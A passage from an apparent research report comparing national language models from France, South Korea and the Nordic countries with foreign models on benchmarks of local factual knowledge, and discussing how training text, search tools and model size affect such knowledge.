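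Luciole-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are a better match, and Qwen leads by two points. Part of that lead comes from the scoring rule. Without solved examples in the prompt, Luciole chose "I don't know" on 11% of questions and Qwen on 1%. If both had guessed on those questions, with a one-in-four chance of being right, Luciole would have finished slightly ahead. With three examples, Luciole rarely chose "I don't know" and trailed by 1.4 points. The two models perform about equally well, as did the home and foreign models of equal size in the tests by Chae and colleagues.

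Luciole-8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by three points, although Meta used at least twice as much training text. The larger share of French in Luciole's training text is a plausible reason, but Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and training methods have improved since then.

Training on French text doesn't guarantee a good score. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English models from Inria, France's national computer science institute, that were meant to be "more culturally-oriented". Gaperon-8B scored six points below Luciole-8B. Gaperon's developers had selected web pages for writing quality, and found that this improved the model's own writing but lowered its benchmark scores. Well-written pages may contain fewer of the facts that benchmarks test.

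The older CroissantLLM scored no better than chance, although *CroissantLLM*, the paper that introduced it, reports that half of its training text was French. The score probably reflects the multiple-choice format more than the model's knowledge. Without examples, it picked option C on 48% of questions; with one example, it picked B on 54%. When Chen and colleagues asked for free answers in French, it got more right than a Qwen model of similar size. Newer models of about that size could handle the format, and the French and foreign models again scored about the same, with 44.9% for Luciole-1B and 44.1% for Llama 3.2 1B.

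CARTE also includes two further-trained versions of Mistral 7B. With three examples in the prompt, the original model scored 61.2%. Claire-Mistral, trained further on French conversations, scored 60.1%, and Occiglot, trained further on text in five European languages, scored 64.2%. Conversations may contain few facts about the regions, so the kind of French text may matter as well as the amount.

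### Better on history than on the economy

Luciole-8B and Qwen3.5-9B have similar totals, but they differ by theme. These scores come from the run without examples:

| Theme | Luciole-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Territory and planning | 72.9% | 63.6% |
| Farming and local produce | 72.3% | 68.8% |
| History and heritage | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Culture and traditions | 77.0% | 74.6% |
| Institutions and governance | 80.4% | 83.6% |
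| Economy and industry | 58.4% | 71.8% |
| Demography | 53.9% | 68.6% |

The French training text may explain some of this. According to Hunter, nearly all the French text that did not come from the web was scanned documents. Much of it is older works that are out of copyright. These contain plenty of regional history, but not the answer to a CARTE question about which industry dominated the town of Oyonnax in 2011 (plastics).

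The scores are harder to compare because some models declined to answer more often than others. EuroLLM-9B chose "I don't know" about as often as Luciole-8B, and it too did well on history and culture but badly on the economy and demography. Both models may have declined mainly when a question called for a statistic. But Luciole-23B declined only 3% of the time and still scored 64% on demography, below the much smaller Qwen model. The weakness therefore seems to be partly a lack of knowledge, which would matter to a ministry that wants a model for policy work.

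### The gap to frontier models

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.2% on CARTE, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 85.4%. Luciole-23B scored about 20 points lower than Gemini and about 10 points lower than GLM.

An earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which may inflate Gemini's score and explain some of its lead over GLM. The phrasing could be familiar to a newer model from the same family, or the newer model could recognise the wrong answers its predecessor tends to invent. GLM had no part in writing the questions and still beat every open-weight model by a wide margin, so authorship doesn't explain its lead over Luciole.

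Almeida Carneiro and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty, but in a way that makes the comparison unfair to the smaller models. A question counted as hard if no more than about 40% of the open-weight models got it right, so those models were bound to do badly on the hard questions. The sorting did not use the frontier models' answers. Without examples, Luciole-23B scored 37% on the hard questions, GLM-5.3 69% and Gemini 89%.

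This sorting does not affect the overall scores, which cover all 3,132 questions. Removing 41 questions that nearly all the open-weight models had missed probably raised those models' scores slightly.

The scoring method may have helped the frontier models. For the open-weight models, the team took the letter each model gave the highest probability as its answer, without letting it write anything. The frontier models wrote out their answers, which may have let them reason first. On a question like the one about Corsica, a model could reach the right answer by connecting the date to the territory.

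The test included no large French model either. The largest Mistral model tested was Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2024, although a far larger Mistral model had come close to GPT-4o in French that year. CARTE shows that small French models know much less about France than foreign frontier models do, but a French frontier model might do much better.

### Paris and the other regions

In the run without examples, the open-weight models did best on questions about France as a whole, averaging 68.0%. Their best regional score was 63.5%, on Île-de-France, which contains Paris. They scored 51.9% on Occitanie, in the south, and 51.7% on Centre-Val de Loire, south-west of Paris, which was the lowest regional score and about 12 points below Île-de-France.

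Almeida Carneiro and colleagues found a similar ranking of regions among French, European and general models, and attribute it to how much the training text covers each region. The mix of questions probably also affects the ranking. Institutions, the best-known theme, account for 13% of the questions about Île-de-France and 4% of those about Centre-Val de Loire. Demography, one of the least-known themes, accounts for 5% and 15% respectively.

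A region's distance from Paris does not reliably predict how well the models know it. Corsica, the least populous region, came second with 60.2%, while Centre-Val de Loire scored lower despite bordering Île-de-France. Corsica's distinctive history and language may attract more writing than its population would suggest, or make wrong answers easier to rule out.

French training did not reduce these differences between regions. Luciole-8B beat Qwen3.5-9B by three points on Île-de-France but trailed it by seven on Centre-Val de Loire and nine on Normandy. Its scores for Île-de-France and Centre-Val de Loire were 21 points apart, compared with 11 for Qwen and 16 for the larger Luciole. Only 137 questions cover Centre-Val de Loire, so these gaps are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that a French corpus helps most where foreign models are weakest.

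A national corpus can therefore overrepresent Paris, where ministries, publishers and national media are concentrated. Collecting more of what they write may not add much about Normandy. Developers who want a model to serve the whole country may have to collect regional newspapers, local archives and regional government publications.

### Regional French

French varies by region. In the south-west, for example, people call a *pain au chocolat* a *chocolatine*. The 220 questions in CARTE-LV, a subset of CARTE, test such differences in vocabulary, grammar and expressions, usually with a short everyday scene. Many of the answers are facts specific to a region, so a French model should do well on them.

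The French models had no consistent advantage. Luciole-23B led Qwen3.5-9B by nearly three points on the whole test, but the two tied on regional French at 76.2%. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, with 8 billion parameters, matched them. Mistral Nemo did best, but there were so few questions that its lead amounts to three or four answers.

Almeida Carneiro and colleagues suggest that regional French is as scarce in French-focused training text as in multilingual collections. Luciole's developers included regional languages such as Breton, Corsican and Occitan, some varieties of French, and several creoles, which together made up 0.4% of the training text. Breton and Occitan are separate languages, so text in them may teach a model little about how people in Brittany or Toulouse speak French.

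The models had many of the same weaknesses. Without examples, Luciole-23B answered 95% of the questions about Burgundy and its neighbour Franche-Comté correctly, but only 47% of those about Centre-Val de Loire. Qwen3.5-9B scored 95% and 41%. Each region has only 11 to 21 of these questions, but the similar results from a French and a Chinese model suggest that both lack the same material or that some of the questions are confusing.

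### Quizzes and immigration law

The models ranked differently on French quiz questions. On the French version of the 3,300-question set in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, a paper from the institute that built Gaperon, Gaperon-8B scored 49% and Lucie-7B 47%. Mistral's Ministral 8B and Spain's Salamandra 7B both scored 62%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43%, six points below Gaperon, although it had beaten Gaperon by eight points on CARTE.

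The quiz has more questions about films, celebrities and sport, and it scores the probability a model gives to each full answer instead of to the answer's letter. Either difference could help explain the reversal. A lead of two or three points on one French benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model knows France better.

The six hardest of the quiz's 288 topics included French cheeses and the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard. On these six topics, the models scored close to chance even on questions for beginners, and five French speakers did better. Searching the web raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on the full French collection of 8,640 questions from 47% to 79%, a much larger difference than any gap between Luciole and foreign models of similar size.

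The same approach helped with French law. In *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law*, Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy (2026) wrote 52 profiles of fictional foreign recruits and asked models which residence permit each person needed, which documents to supply and which laws applied. They tested two sizes of Qwen3.5 and no French model. Both sizes gave better administrative guidance, especially on the type of permit, when a system first retrieved relevant texts.

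## South Korea's national models on Korean facts

South Korea has built national models many times larger than the small French models tested on CARTE. Researchers have tested Korean models on multiple-choice exams and short free-answer questions, and with supplied facts and web search. In 2024 tests by Chae and colleagues, Naver's HyperClovaX trailed GPT-4o by 16 points on questions about Korea, but most of the models in this section are newer.

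### A government contest

The South Korean government launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025 and chose five teams to compete. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, the government wanted a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models. That target concerns general performance, so a model could meet it without answering questions about Korea more accurately than foreign models do.

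Three of the five teams reached the second evaluation. Motif Technologies, a startup, joined them through an extra call for entries, as 정 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다*. In August 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT eliminated Motif. That left teams led by LG AI Research, the phone company SK Telecom and the startup Upstage, according to Lee (2026) in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

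Motif objected to its elimination because its model scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general test of ability. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores as 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the contest's 100 points, with 35 for experts' judgements and 25 for users' ratings (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*). None of these figures measures knowledge of Korea separately, so surviving the contest is weak evidence that a model knows the country well.

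Nam reports that by the end of September the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation, although the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the project would continue. In October the plan was to pick two finalists in February 2027. A separate programme to build a frontier model is due to start a month later with 4.7 trillion won. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes doubts about how the two efforts will divide the work.

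### The models and their training text

The project's Korean name includes the word "independent" (독자), and Korean developers differ in how much they reuse existing models. Upstage trained the first Solar Open from scratch. For Solar Open 2, it copied about 2% of the new model's starting parameters from the first and set the rest to random values before training. Naver's HyperCLOVA X 32B Think reads images with a component from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, which should have little effect on what the model knows about Korea. By contrast, SK Telecom's older A.X-4.0 is entirely an adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

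| Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | 236 billion, 23 billion used at a time |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | 519 billion |
| Solar Open | Upstage | 102 billion, 12 billion used at a time |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion, 15 billion used at a time |
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | Naver | 32 billion |

Solar Open 2 dates from July 2026 and the others from January. SK Telecom has since built A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026). Naver is not among the three remaining teams.

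A national model can be trained mostly on text in other languages. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes about 12 trillion tokens of training text. English makes up more than 80% of the main mixture of 10 trillion tokens, which leaves less than 2 trillion for Korean and every other language. About 60% of the mixture is synthetic (computer-generated) text, which can reword facts but is unlikely to supply those recorded only in Korean archives.

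Naver Cloud chose a more Korean mixture. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a first training stage of 6 trillion tokens, mostly Korean and English. The developers found that a filter designed for English educational pages worked badly on Korean ones, often throwing out useful documents because they had nothing to do with school subjects. Much of Naver's Korean text consists of game guides, consumer reviews and travel guides, which probably contain many everyday local facts. The team therefore trained a separate filter for Korean. France's Gaperon may have similarly lost facts to a filter for writing quality.

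A model built in South Korea can process Korean text more efficiently, whether or not it knows more Korean facts. Upstage designed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with Korean in mind. Foreign models need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens for the same Korean text, which makes each answer slower and more expensive to produce.

### Culture exams and licensing exams

Korean developers usually report several exam scores, which measure different things. CLIcK has 1,995 multiple-choice questions from official exams and teaching materials. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks how many justices sit on the Constitutional Court (nine). Many CLIcK questions test Korean grammar and reading, so a good score does not come from facts alone. HAE-RAE covers cultural knowledge, vocabulary and common sense.

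KMMLU-Pro tests professional knowledge with 2,822 questions from the licensing exams for 14 professions in fields such as law, tax, accounting and medicine. Some of this knowledge is specifically Korean, such as tax rules, but much of medicine is the same everywhere. LG AI Research, which built K-EXAONE, also publishes KMMLU-Pro.

### What Upstage reports

Upstage compared six models on nine Korean tests, and Solar Open 2 had the highest average. These are its scores and those of three rivals, with an added average for the six public tests:

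| Test | Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIcK | 90.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 53.5 |
| HAE-RAE 1.1 | 73.8 | 73.1 | 69.4 | 38.5 |
| KMMLU-Pro | 78.4 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 67.9 |
| KBL (law) | 75.5 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 69.9 |
| KorMedMCQA (medicine) | 93.0 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 87.0 |
| Average of all nine tests | 85.4 | 84.9 | 80.8 | 69.6 |
| Average of the six public tests | 83.9 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 67.9 |

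Upstage made three of the nine tests. Solar Open 2 leads GPT-5.4 mini by 4.6 points across all nine, but by less than one point on the public tests, one of which covers mathematics. Most of the difference comes from Ko-GDPval, Upstage's test of Korean office work, where Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4. Its tasks include preparing a report and spreadsheet for a financial regulator from supplied files, so the score reflects skill with documents as well as knowledge of Korea.

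The choice of comparison models matters even more. Upstage limited the open-weight models in its main comparison to those with fewer than 320 billion parameters, which is reasonable for a model with 250 billion. But the two closed models are small, fast versions from OpenAI and Anthropic rather than their best ones, even though GPT-5.5 was already available. Upstage tested the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro only on office work, where it scored 86.9. The table therefore shows that Solar Open 2 matches good foreign models of its size, but not how it compares with a frontier model.

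Haiku's results also look odd because it scored far lower on CLIcK than on KMMLU-Pro, whereas the other models scored higher on CLIcK. It may have answered in a format the scoring software did not recognise, in which case its average is a poor measure of its knowledge.

Solar Open 2 has a small lead over DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini on both culture tests but no consistent lead on the professional ones. Its lead over GPT-5.4 mini on CLIcK is about 22 questions out of 1,995. Between the first Solar Open and Solar Open 2, the KMMLU-Pro score rose from 64.0 to 78.4, but the HAE-RAE score rose only from 73.3 to 73.8. More parameters and better training seem to have helped much more with professional exams than with culture and vocabulary.

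Upstage also ran a blind comparison of answers to 835 turns of Korean conversation. Solar Open 2 won 44% of the comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Flash won 27%, and the rest were ties. Solar won 21% of the comparisons because DeepSeek's answer contained a factual error or was garbled, while DeepSeek won 8.5% because Solar's answer had one of these faults. This is a larger home advantage than in the exams, but the comparison covers only one rival and counts factual errors together with bad Korean.

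### What Naver reports

Naver compared HyperCLOVA X 32B Think with models of 32 to 38 billion parameters. One of them, LG's EXAONE 4.0, is also Korean. For Qwen3-VL, the table in Naver's report gives two scores on most text tests, the second in brackets:

| Test | HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | EXAONE 4.0 32B | Qwen3-VL 32B | InternVL3.5 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIcK | 75.2 | 73.1 | 62.4 (72.3) | 62.7 |
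| HAE-RAE 1.0 | 87.4 | 64.3 | 51.5 (72.9) | 43.0 |
| KMMLU | 71.3 | 75.2 | 47.4 (72.1) | 61.2 |

The comparison between Naver's model and Qwen depends heavily on which of Qwen's scores is used. With the lower scores, Naver's model leads by 13 points on CLIcK and 24 on KMMLU, an older and broader collection of Korean exams than KMMLU-Pro. With the higher scores, it leads by three points on CLIcK and trails by one on KMMLU. Naver Cloud used software to extract the answers and counted any that the software could not find as wrong, so some low scores may reflect how the answers were formatted.

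The exception is HAE-RAE, where Naver's model leads by at least 14 points, whichever score is used for Qwen. Together with the Upstage results, this suggests that domestic training helps more with Korean culture than with professional exams. But EXAONE, which is also Korean, scored 23 points below Naver's model on HAE-RAE, even though it did best of the four on KMMLU. The developers' choice of training text may matter more than their nationality.

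### Short questions without answer options

To avoid the weaknesses of multiple choice, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) wrote *KoSimpleQA*, a set of 938 questions that each have one short answer, such as who appears on the 50,000-won note. The topics range from history to television shows, and no question requires knowledge of anything after 2023. GPT-4o graded the answers. The team tested only open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the results cover small and medium-sized models but not frontier models.

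| Korean model | Correct | Best foreign model of similar size | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana 1.5 2.1B (Kakao) | 14.6% | Qwen3 1.7B | 1.6% |
| Kanana 1.5 8B (Kakao) | 27.7% | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | 5.3% |
| VARCO 8B (NCSOFT) | 5.3% | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | 5.3% |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B (Naver) | 31.6% | Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 17.2% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | 17.2% | Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 28.3% |

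On KoSimpleQA, Kakao's and Naver's models had a much larger advantage over global models than French models had on CARTE. Naver's 14-billion-parameter model gave twice as many correct answers as Llama 3.1 70B, which is five times its size. Among the largest models of eight families, Llama ranked first and Naver's last on the English test that inspired KoSimpleQA.

The other two Korean developers' models did less well. EXAONE beat Qwen3 32B, which got 10.5% right, but trailed the slightly smaller Gemma 3 27B by 11 points. VARCO, an adapted Llama model, did no better than Llama 3.1 8B. The Thai and Nordic adaptations of Llama also did no better than the original on local exams. Ko and colleagues suggest that the successful models had a larger share of Korean in their pretraining text, which is plausible but hard to check.

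Naver employees wrote much of the study, and the way they chose questions may have favoured their company's models. They kept a question only if at least one of four strong models, three American and one from Naver, got it wrong. A question could therefore stay in the test if Naver's model knew the answer but an American one did not. A question that only Naver's model got wrong could also stay, but there were three American models that could fail and only one Korean. Kakao's result is reassuring because the selection used none of its models.

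Model size also affects accuracy on Korean facts. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of correct answers rose from 7% for the model with 4 billion parameters to 17% for the one with 12 billion and 28% for the one with 27 billion, which was close to the best Korean model's score.

### Refusals, reasoning and the language of the question

These models rarely declined to answer, even when they could not answer correctly. Naver's model declined 6% of the questions and got 62% wrong, while Gemma 3 27B declined none and got 72% wrong. When asked for their confidence, the models often gave figures near 100%, even for wrong answers. The home models' greater local knowledge led to more correct answers, but they were still not good at identifying questions they could not answer.

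The team also turned on reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This raised the Naver model's score from 31.6% to 34.0% and Qwen3 32B's from 10.5% to 12.5%, but lowered EXAONE's by about one point. Reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact but cannot supply a missing one. With reasoning on, Naver's model also declined to answer less often, so its share of wrong answers rose by two points.

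The language of the question had a much larger effect. The team translated the questions into English and had a person check the translations:

| Model | Korean, no reasoning | Korean, reasoning | English, no reasoning | English, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B | 31.6% | 34.0% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 17.2% | 16.1% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.5% | 12.5% | 14.5% | 14.9% |

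In English, Naver's model declined 45% of the questions. With reasoning, it declined less than 1% and its score nearly doubled, so it had been declining some questions it could answer. It still only matched Qwen, and its home advantage existed only in Korean. Zhang and colleagues found that the language of the question affects home models' access to local facts more than foreign models', and KoSimpleQA shows that this effect can be large.

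### Do home models lack facts or fail to use them?

The models tested in KoSimpleQA are now more than a year old. KLEAR, published in November 2026, covers K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and the first Solar Open, and examines why they fail. A model can fail because it doesn't know a rule or because it applies a rule it knows to the wrong case. Only a lack of knowledge would justify collecting more local text.

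Kim and colleagues began with 7,340 questions from CLIcK, KMMLU-Pro and KMMLU-Redux, a collection of technical exams. A.X K1 answered about 77% correctly, K-EXAONE 75% and Solar Open 69%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then reviewed the reasoning behind each wrong answer and classified the errors. The main cause was a missing or misremembered fact in 59% of them and misusing a correct one in 30%. The rest were mostly unusable answers and faulty questions.

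To check this, the team gave K-EXAONE and Solar Open the correct facts for some of the questions they had missed. When GPT-5.4 had attributed the error to a misremembered fact, the two models corrected 91% and 85% of their answers, respectively. So the Korean models' errors on ordinary exams are mostly due to a lack of facts about the subject.

About 61% of those exam questions required only recalling a fact, so the team built a harder set. For each of 165 old questions, GPT-5.5 listed the facts needed to answer it and wrote new questions that used the same facts in a more complicated case. The team discarded any question that a small model, GPT-5-nano, could answer, and native speakers checked the ones the team planned to use. This produced 287 questions with four or five options each.

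One question is what to call the method in which an investigator seals fire debris in a can, warms it and hangs a piece of activated carbon inside the lid to catch traces of fuel. The answer is adsorption, because the carbon captures the vapour on its surface, but other details suggest steam distillation, solvent extraction or sampling the air above the debris.

Eight models answered every question under three conditions:

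1. **Closed-book.** The model saw only the question and the options.
2. **Facts supplied.** It also received three relevant statements, such as definitions of the methods.
3. **Facts and application supplied.** It received further statements on how the facts apply, for example that the means of capture decides the method, not the place where the carbon hangs.

On the question about fire debris, A.X K1 first chose air sampling. When given the definitions, it switched to solvent extraction, which is also wrong. It chose the correct answer, adsorption, only when it was also given the statements on how to apply the definitions.

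| Model | Closed-book | Facts supplied | Facts and application supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 46.7% | 80.1% | 89.9% |
| A.X K1 | 42.5% | 70.0% | 82.9% |
| Solar Open | 31.7% | 68.3% | 80.5% |
| Aya Expanse 32B (Canada) | 24.0% | 39.7% | 53.0% |
| GLM-4.7 (China) | 61.3% | 84.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5 (China) | 71.1% | 84.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (US) | 84.7% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (US) | 92.0% | 95.8% | 97.9% |

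On average, the three Korean models got 60% of the questions wrong without help. Supplying facts removed a little more than half of those errors, and explaining how to apply the facts removed about another fifth. A quarter remained even with both kinds of help.

However, when GPT-5.4 classified the Korean models' closed-book errors on these harder questions, it attributed about 72% to misuse of facts and only 21% to missing facts. This is compatible with the results of the experiment with supplied facts if the models had often learned a rule without learning its exceptions precisely. They would then misapply the rule, and a precise statement of it would fix the error. Whether such errors count as missing knowledge or poor application is partly a matter of definition. The experiment with supplied facts is the better guide to what would help, because it directly measures how the answers change.

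The test cannot establish that foreign frontier models know far more, although the closed-book column seems to show this. Nearly all the original questions were ones that at least two of the three Korean models had got wrong. The new questions use the same facts, so the Korean models were likely to do badly on them. GPT-5.5 also wrote and checked the questions, which may have helped GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model from the same company.

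Many of the questions are not about Korea either. The chemistry of fire debris, for example, is the same everywhere, and 105 of the 130 questions derived from CLIcK test the Korean language rather than Korean culture. Only 46 of the 287 questions fall under law and administration or history and society.

When the models were given the facts, K-EXAONE's deficit to Qwen3.5 fell from 24 points to five, and its deficit to GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 45 to 16. With both kinds of help, K-EXAONE and Qwen3.5 were level. Relevant documents should also narrow the gap when the home model is ahead, so a government office that gives its chatbot the right regulations has less reason to choose a model based on how well it recalls them.

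### Searching the Korean web

KLEAR gave the model the right facts, but chatbot users usually depend on the model to find them. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 300 human-written questions about Korea, each requiring at least four steps or conditions. To answer one, the model must find a poem in a 2018 mock university entrance exam, identify the poet, find the tenth collection published in the poet's lifetime, and give the title of its thirteenth poem. More than a third of the questions concern entertainment and media.

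Every model had one attempt per question and could run up to ten searches, all through the same American search service, Perplexity. The questions are hard for people too. Native speakers with a search engine and half an hour per question solved one of 30 sampled questions, while GPT-5.5 solved 15.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (US) | 30.7% |
| GLM-5.1 (China) | 30.7% |
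| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (China) | 30.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (US) | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6 35B (China) | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (US) | 11.3% |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea) | 10.3% |
| A.X-4.0 (South Korea) | 5.3% |
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think (South Korea) | 2.3% |

The three Korean models with scores came last. A fourth, Kakao's Kanana 2, has no score because it often produced search commands that the system could not run. The comparison is incomplete because the team did not test any Solar model, and it tested SK Telecom's A.X-4.0, an older adaptation of Qwen2.5, instead of A.X K1. Size does not explain the result. Gemma 4 31B got ten times as many questions right as Naver's model, which has about the same number of parameters, and twice as many as K-EXAONE, which has more than seven times as many parameters as Gemma.

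The models' main problems were in planning, keeping track of conditions and using tools, rather than a lack of Korean knowledge. Lee and colleagues read the search records and found that K-EXAONE often reached relevant pages but then lost track of the person or work it was looking for. A.X-4.0 made only one or two searches per question on average and tended to accept the first plausible answer. Naver's model started sensibly but rarely produced a properly formed final answer. Training on more Korean newspapers would probably not fix these problems.

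The choice of search service also had a large effect on scores. On a sample of 100 questions, 20 of them machine-written, Gemma scored 29% with Perplexity and K-EXAONE 12%. With another American service, Exa, Gemma fell to 17% and K-EXAONE rose to 15%. The gap shrank from 17 points to two, so part of the foreign models' lead in the main test may depend on how well a model works with a particular search tool. Doubling the number of Perplexity searches raised K-EXAONE's score by four points and lowered Gemma's by one.

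### Whether the home advantage survives a search

In these tests, small Korean models have the clearest home advantage when they answer in Korean from memory. With search, the advantage seems to reverse. Naver's 14-billion-parameter model scored 32% on KoSimpleQA without search, and Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 17%. When newer and larger models from the same two families could search, Naver's scored 2% on K-BrowseComp and Google's scored 23%. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the two benchmarks use different questions. K-BrowseComp questions require long chains of searches, and a question that needs only one search, such as whose face is on a banknote, would be much easier for a weak agent.

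When a person or another program finds the right documents, the model's memory matters less, and on KLEAR the best Korean model came close to Chinese models. When the model has to search for itself, general skill with tools seems to matter more than local knowledge, and the Korean models of early 2026 used tools poorly. That weakness may not last, since Upstage's score on its own test of Korean office work, which requires a model to handle files and produce finished documents, rose from 3.4 to 86.8 between January and July.

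## What Swedish, Norwegian and Basque text adds to a model

Naver's results on Korean facts suggest that local training text matters. Researchers have tested its effect more directly in Swedish, Norwegian and Basque by comparing the same model before and after continued pretraining on such text. The Norwegian team also trained models from scratch, with and without the copyrighted books and newspapers in the national library.

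### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and workplace. They drew these facts at random, so they could calculate how much information each one contained. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits, or the answers to about 16 yes-or-no questions.

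The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models.

Even at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits. Each of the invented biographies takes about 47 bits, not counting the name, so more than 300 million would fit. A small model therefore has plenty of room for facts about Sweden or Norway, but these facts compete with everything else in the training text.

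Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing biographies of invented people with seven times as much "junk" text. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much about these people as they did without the junk. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the models stored almost as much as they had with 100 appearances and no junk. Putting a special marker at the start of every biography raised the amount stored at 100 appearances from a twentieth to half of the junk-free level. A web address such as wikipedia.org can work as a marker, so a national developer might get a similar benefit by labelling text from reliable local sources.

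*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size, and proposes repeating infrequent facts more often during training.

### A small local model against a large global one

The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references allows a rough comparison between a small model trained on text that mentions a fact often and a large one trained on text that mentions it rarely. They estimated α at 1.48, β at 0.46 and γ at −5.19, with the number of parameters P in billions. Suppose a global model has 400 billion parameters and its training text covers a local topic about as well as it would cover a subject with 100 scholarly works. Suppose also that a local model has 8 billion parameters and a hundred times the coverage.

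- Global model: σ(1.48 × 2.602 + 0.46 × 2 − 5.19) = σ(−0.42) = 0.40
- Local model: σ(1.48 × 0.903 + 0.46 × 4 − 5.19) = σ(−2.01) = 0.12

The global model does much better, because a hundred times the coverage makes up for only about four times the parameters. To match it, the local model would need nearly 300,000 times the coverage.

The experiments with invented biographies are more encouraging for the local model. Suppose it sees each local fact 1,000 times and the global model sees each one 100 times, with seven parts of junk in both cases. The local model can then store about 1/1.3 of a bit per parameter, and the global model about 1/20:

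- Local model: 8 billion × 1/1.3 = about 6 billion bits
- Global model: 400 billion × 1/20 = 20 billion bits

The global model can still store more, but the local model's ten times greater exposure makes up for the global model having about fifteen times as many parameters. A global model with 120 billion parameters would roughly match the local one.

The two calculations differ so much partly because the formula probably understates the value of repetition, which the biographies measure directly. A national developer who trains on the same archive several times is closer to the biography case. Neither calculation is a forecast, because the first is based on English references and the second on invented people and much smaller models. But on real Korean facts, Naver's 14-billion-parameter model beat a Llama model five times its size, so more local text can plausibly outweigh a roughly fivefold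 difference in model size.

### How new text displaces old facts

A model stores many facts in the same parameters, so training that makes a new answer more likely also shifts parameters that other facts depend on. In ordinary pretraining, the older facts keep appearing in the text, and training on them corrects the shift. If a developer switches to text that never mentions those facts, the shift goes uncorrected.

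*Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into a model's pretraining text. Each appearance made the fact slightly easier to recall, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. *LMEnt* (2025) likewise found that a model continued to learn some facts and forget others throughout pretraining.

When a model forgets facts during training, the loss is sometimes temporary. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) trained OLMo 2 1B, an open model, on documents about new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts rose slightly and then dropped. When the new facts were about invented people, recall later recovered even though the model had not seen the old facts again, so training had made them harder to recall without erasing them. Recall did not recover with another kind of new fact.

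The usual remedy is replay, or mixing in text like the original pretraining data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) compared a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on Basque alone with one trained further on Basque and English. Both became about equally good at predicting Basque text. But on a test of learning from examples in the prompt, the Basque-only version fell from 44.7 to 20.1, while the version that also trained on English scored 43.4. The Basque-only version also improved much less on practical tasks. Making smaller adjustments at each training step prevented only part of the damage, and the model learned less Basque.

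Forgetting is common in finished national models too. *Made in Hungary* (2026) compared three Hungarian adaptations with their base models and found some loss on almost every general benchmark.

### Swedish radio guests and ski races

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) counts the facts that Llama 3 8B gained and lost when AI Sweden trained it further on Nordic text. Two student assistants wrote the benchmark's 1,293 questions by hand. Most concern people who hosted the popular radio programme *Sommar i P1* between 2018 and 2024, and about a hundred concern sports events. Many of the subjects get little coverage abroad. One question is what brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides in the Vätternrundan race (Husqvarna).

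Kunz asked for short free answers and checked whether they contained the expected words:

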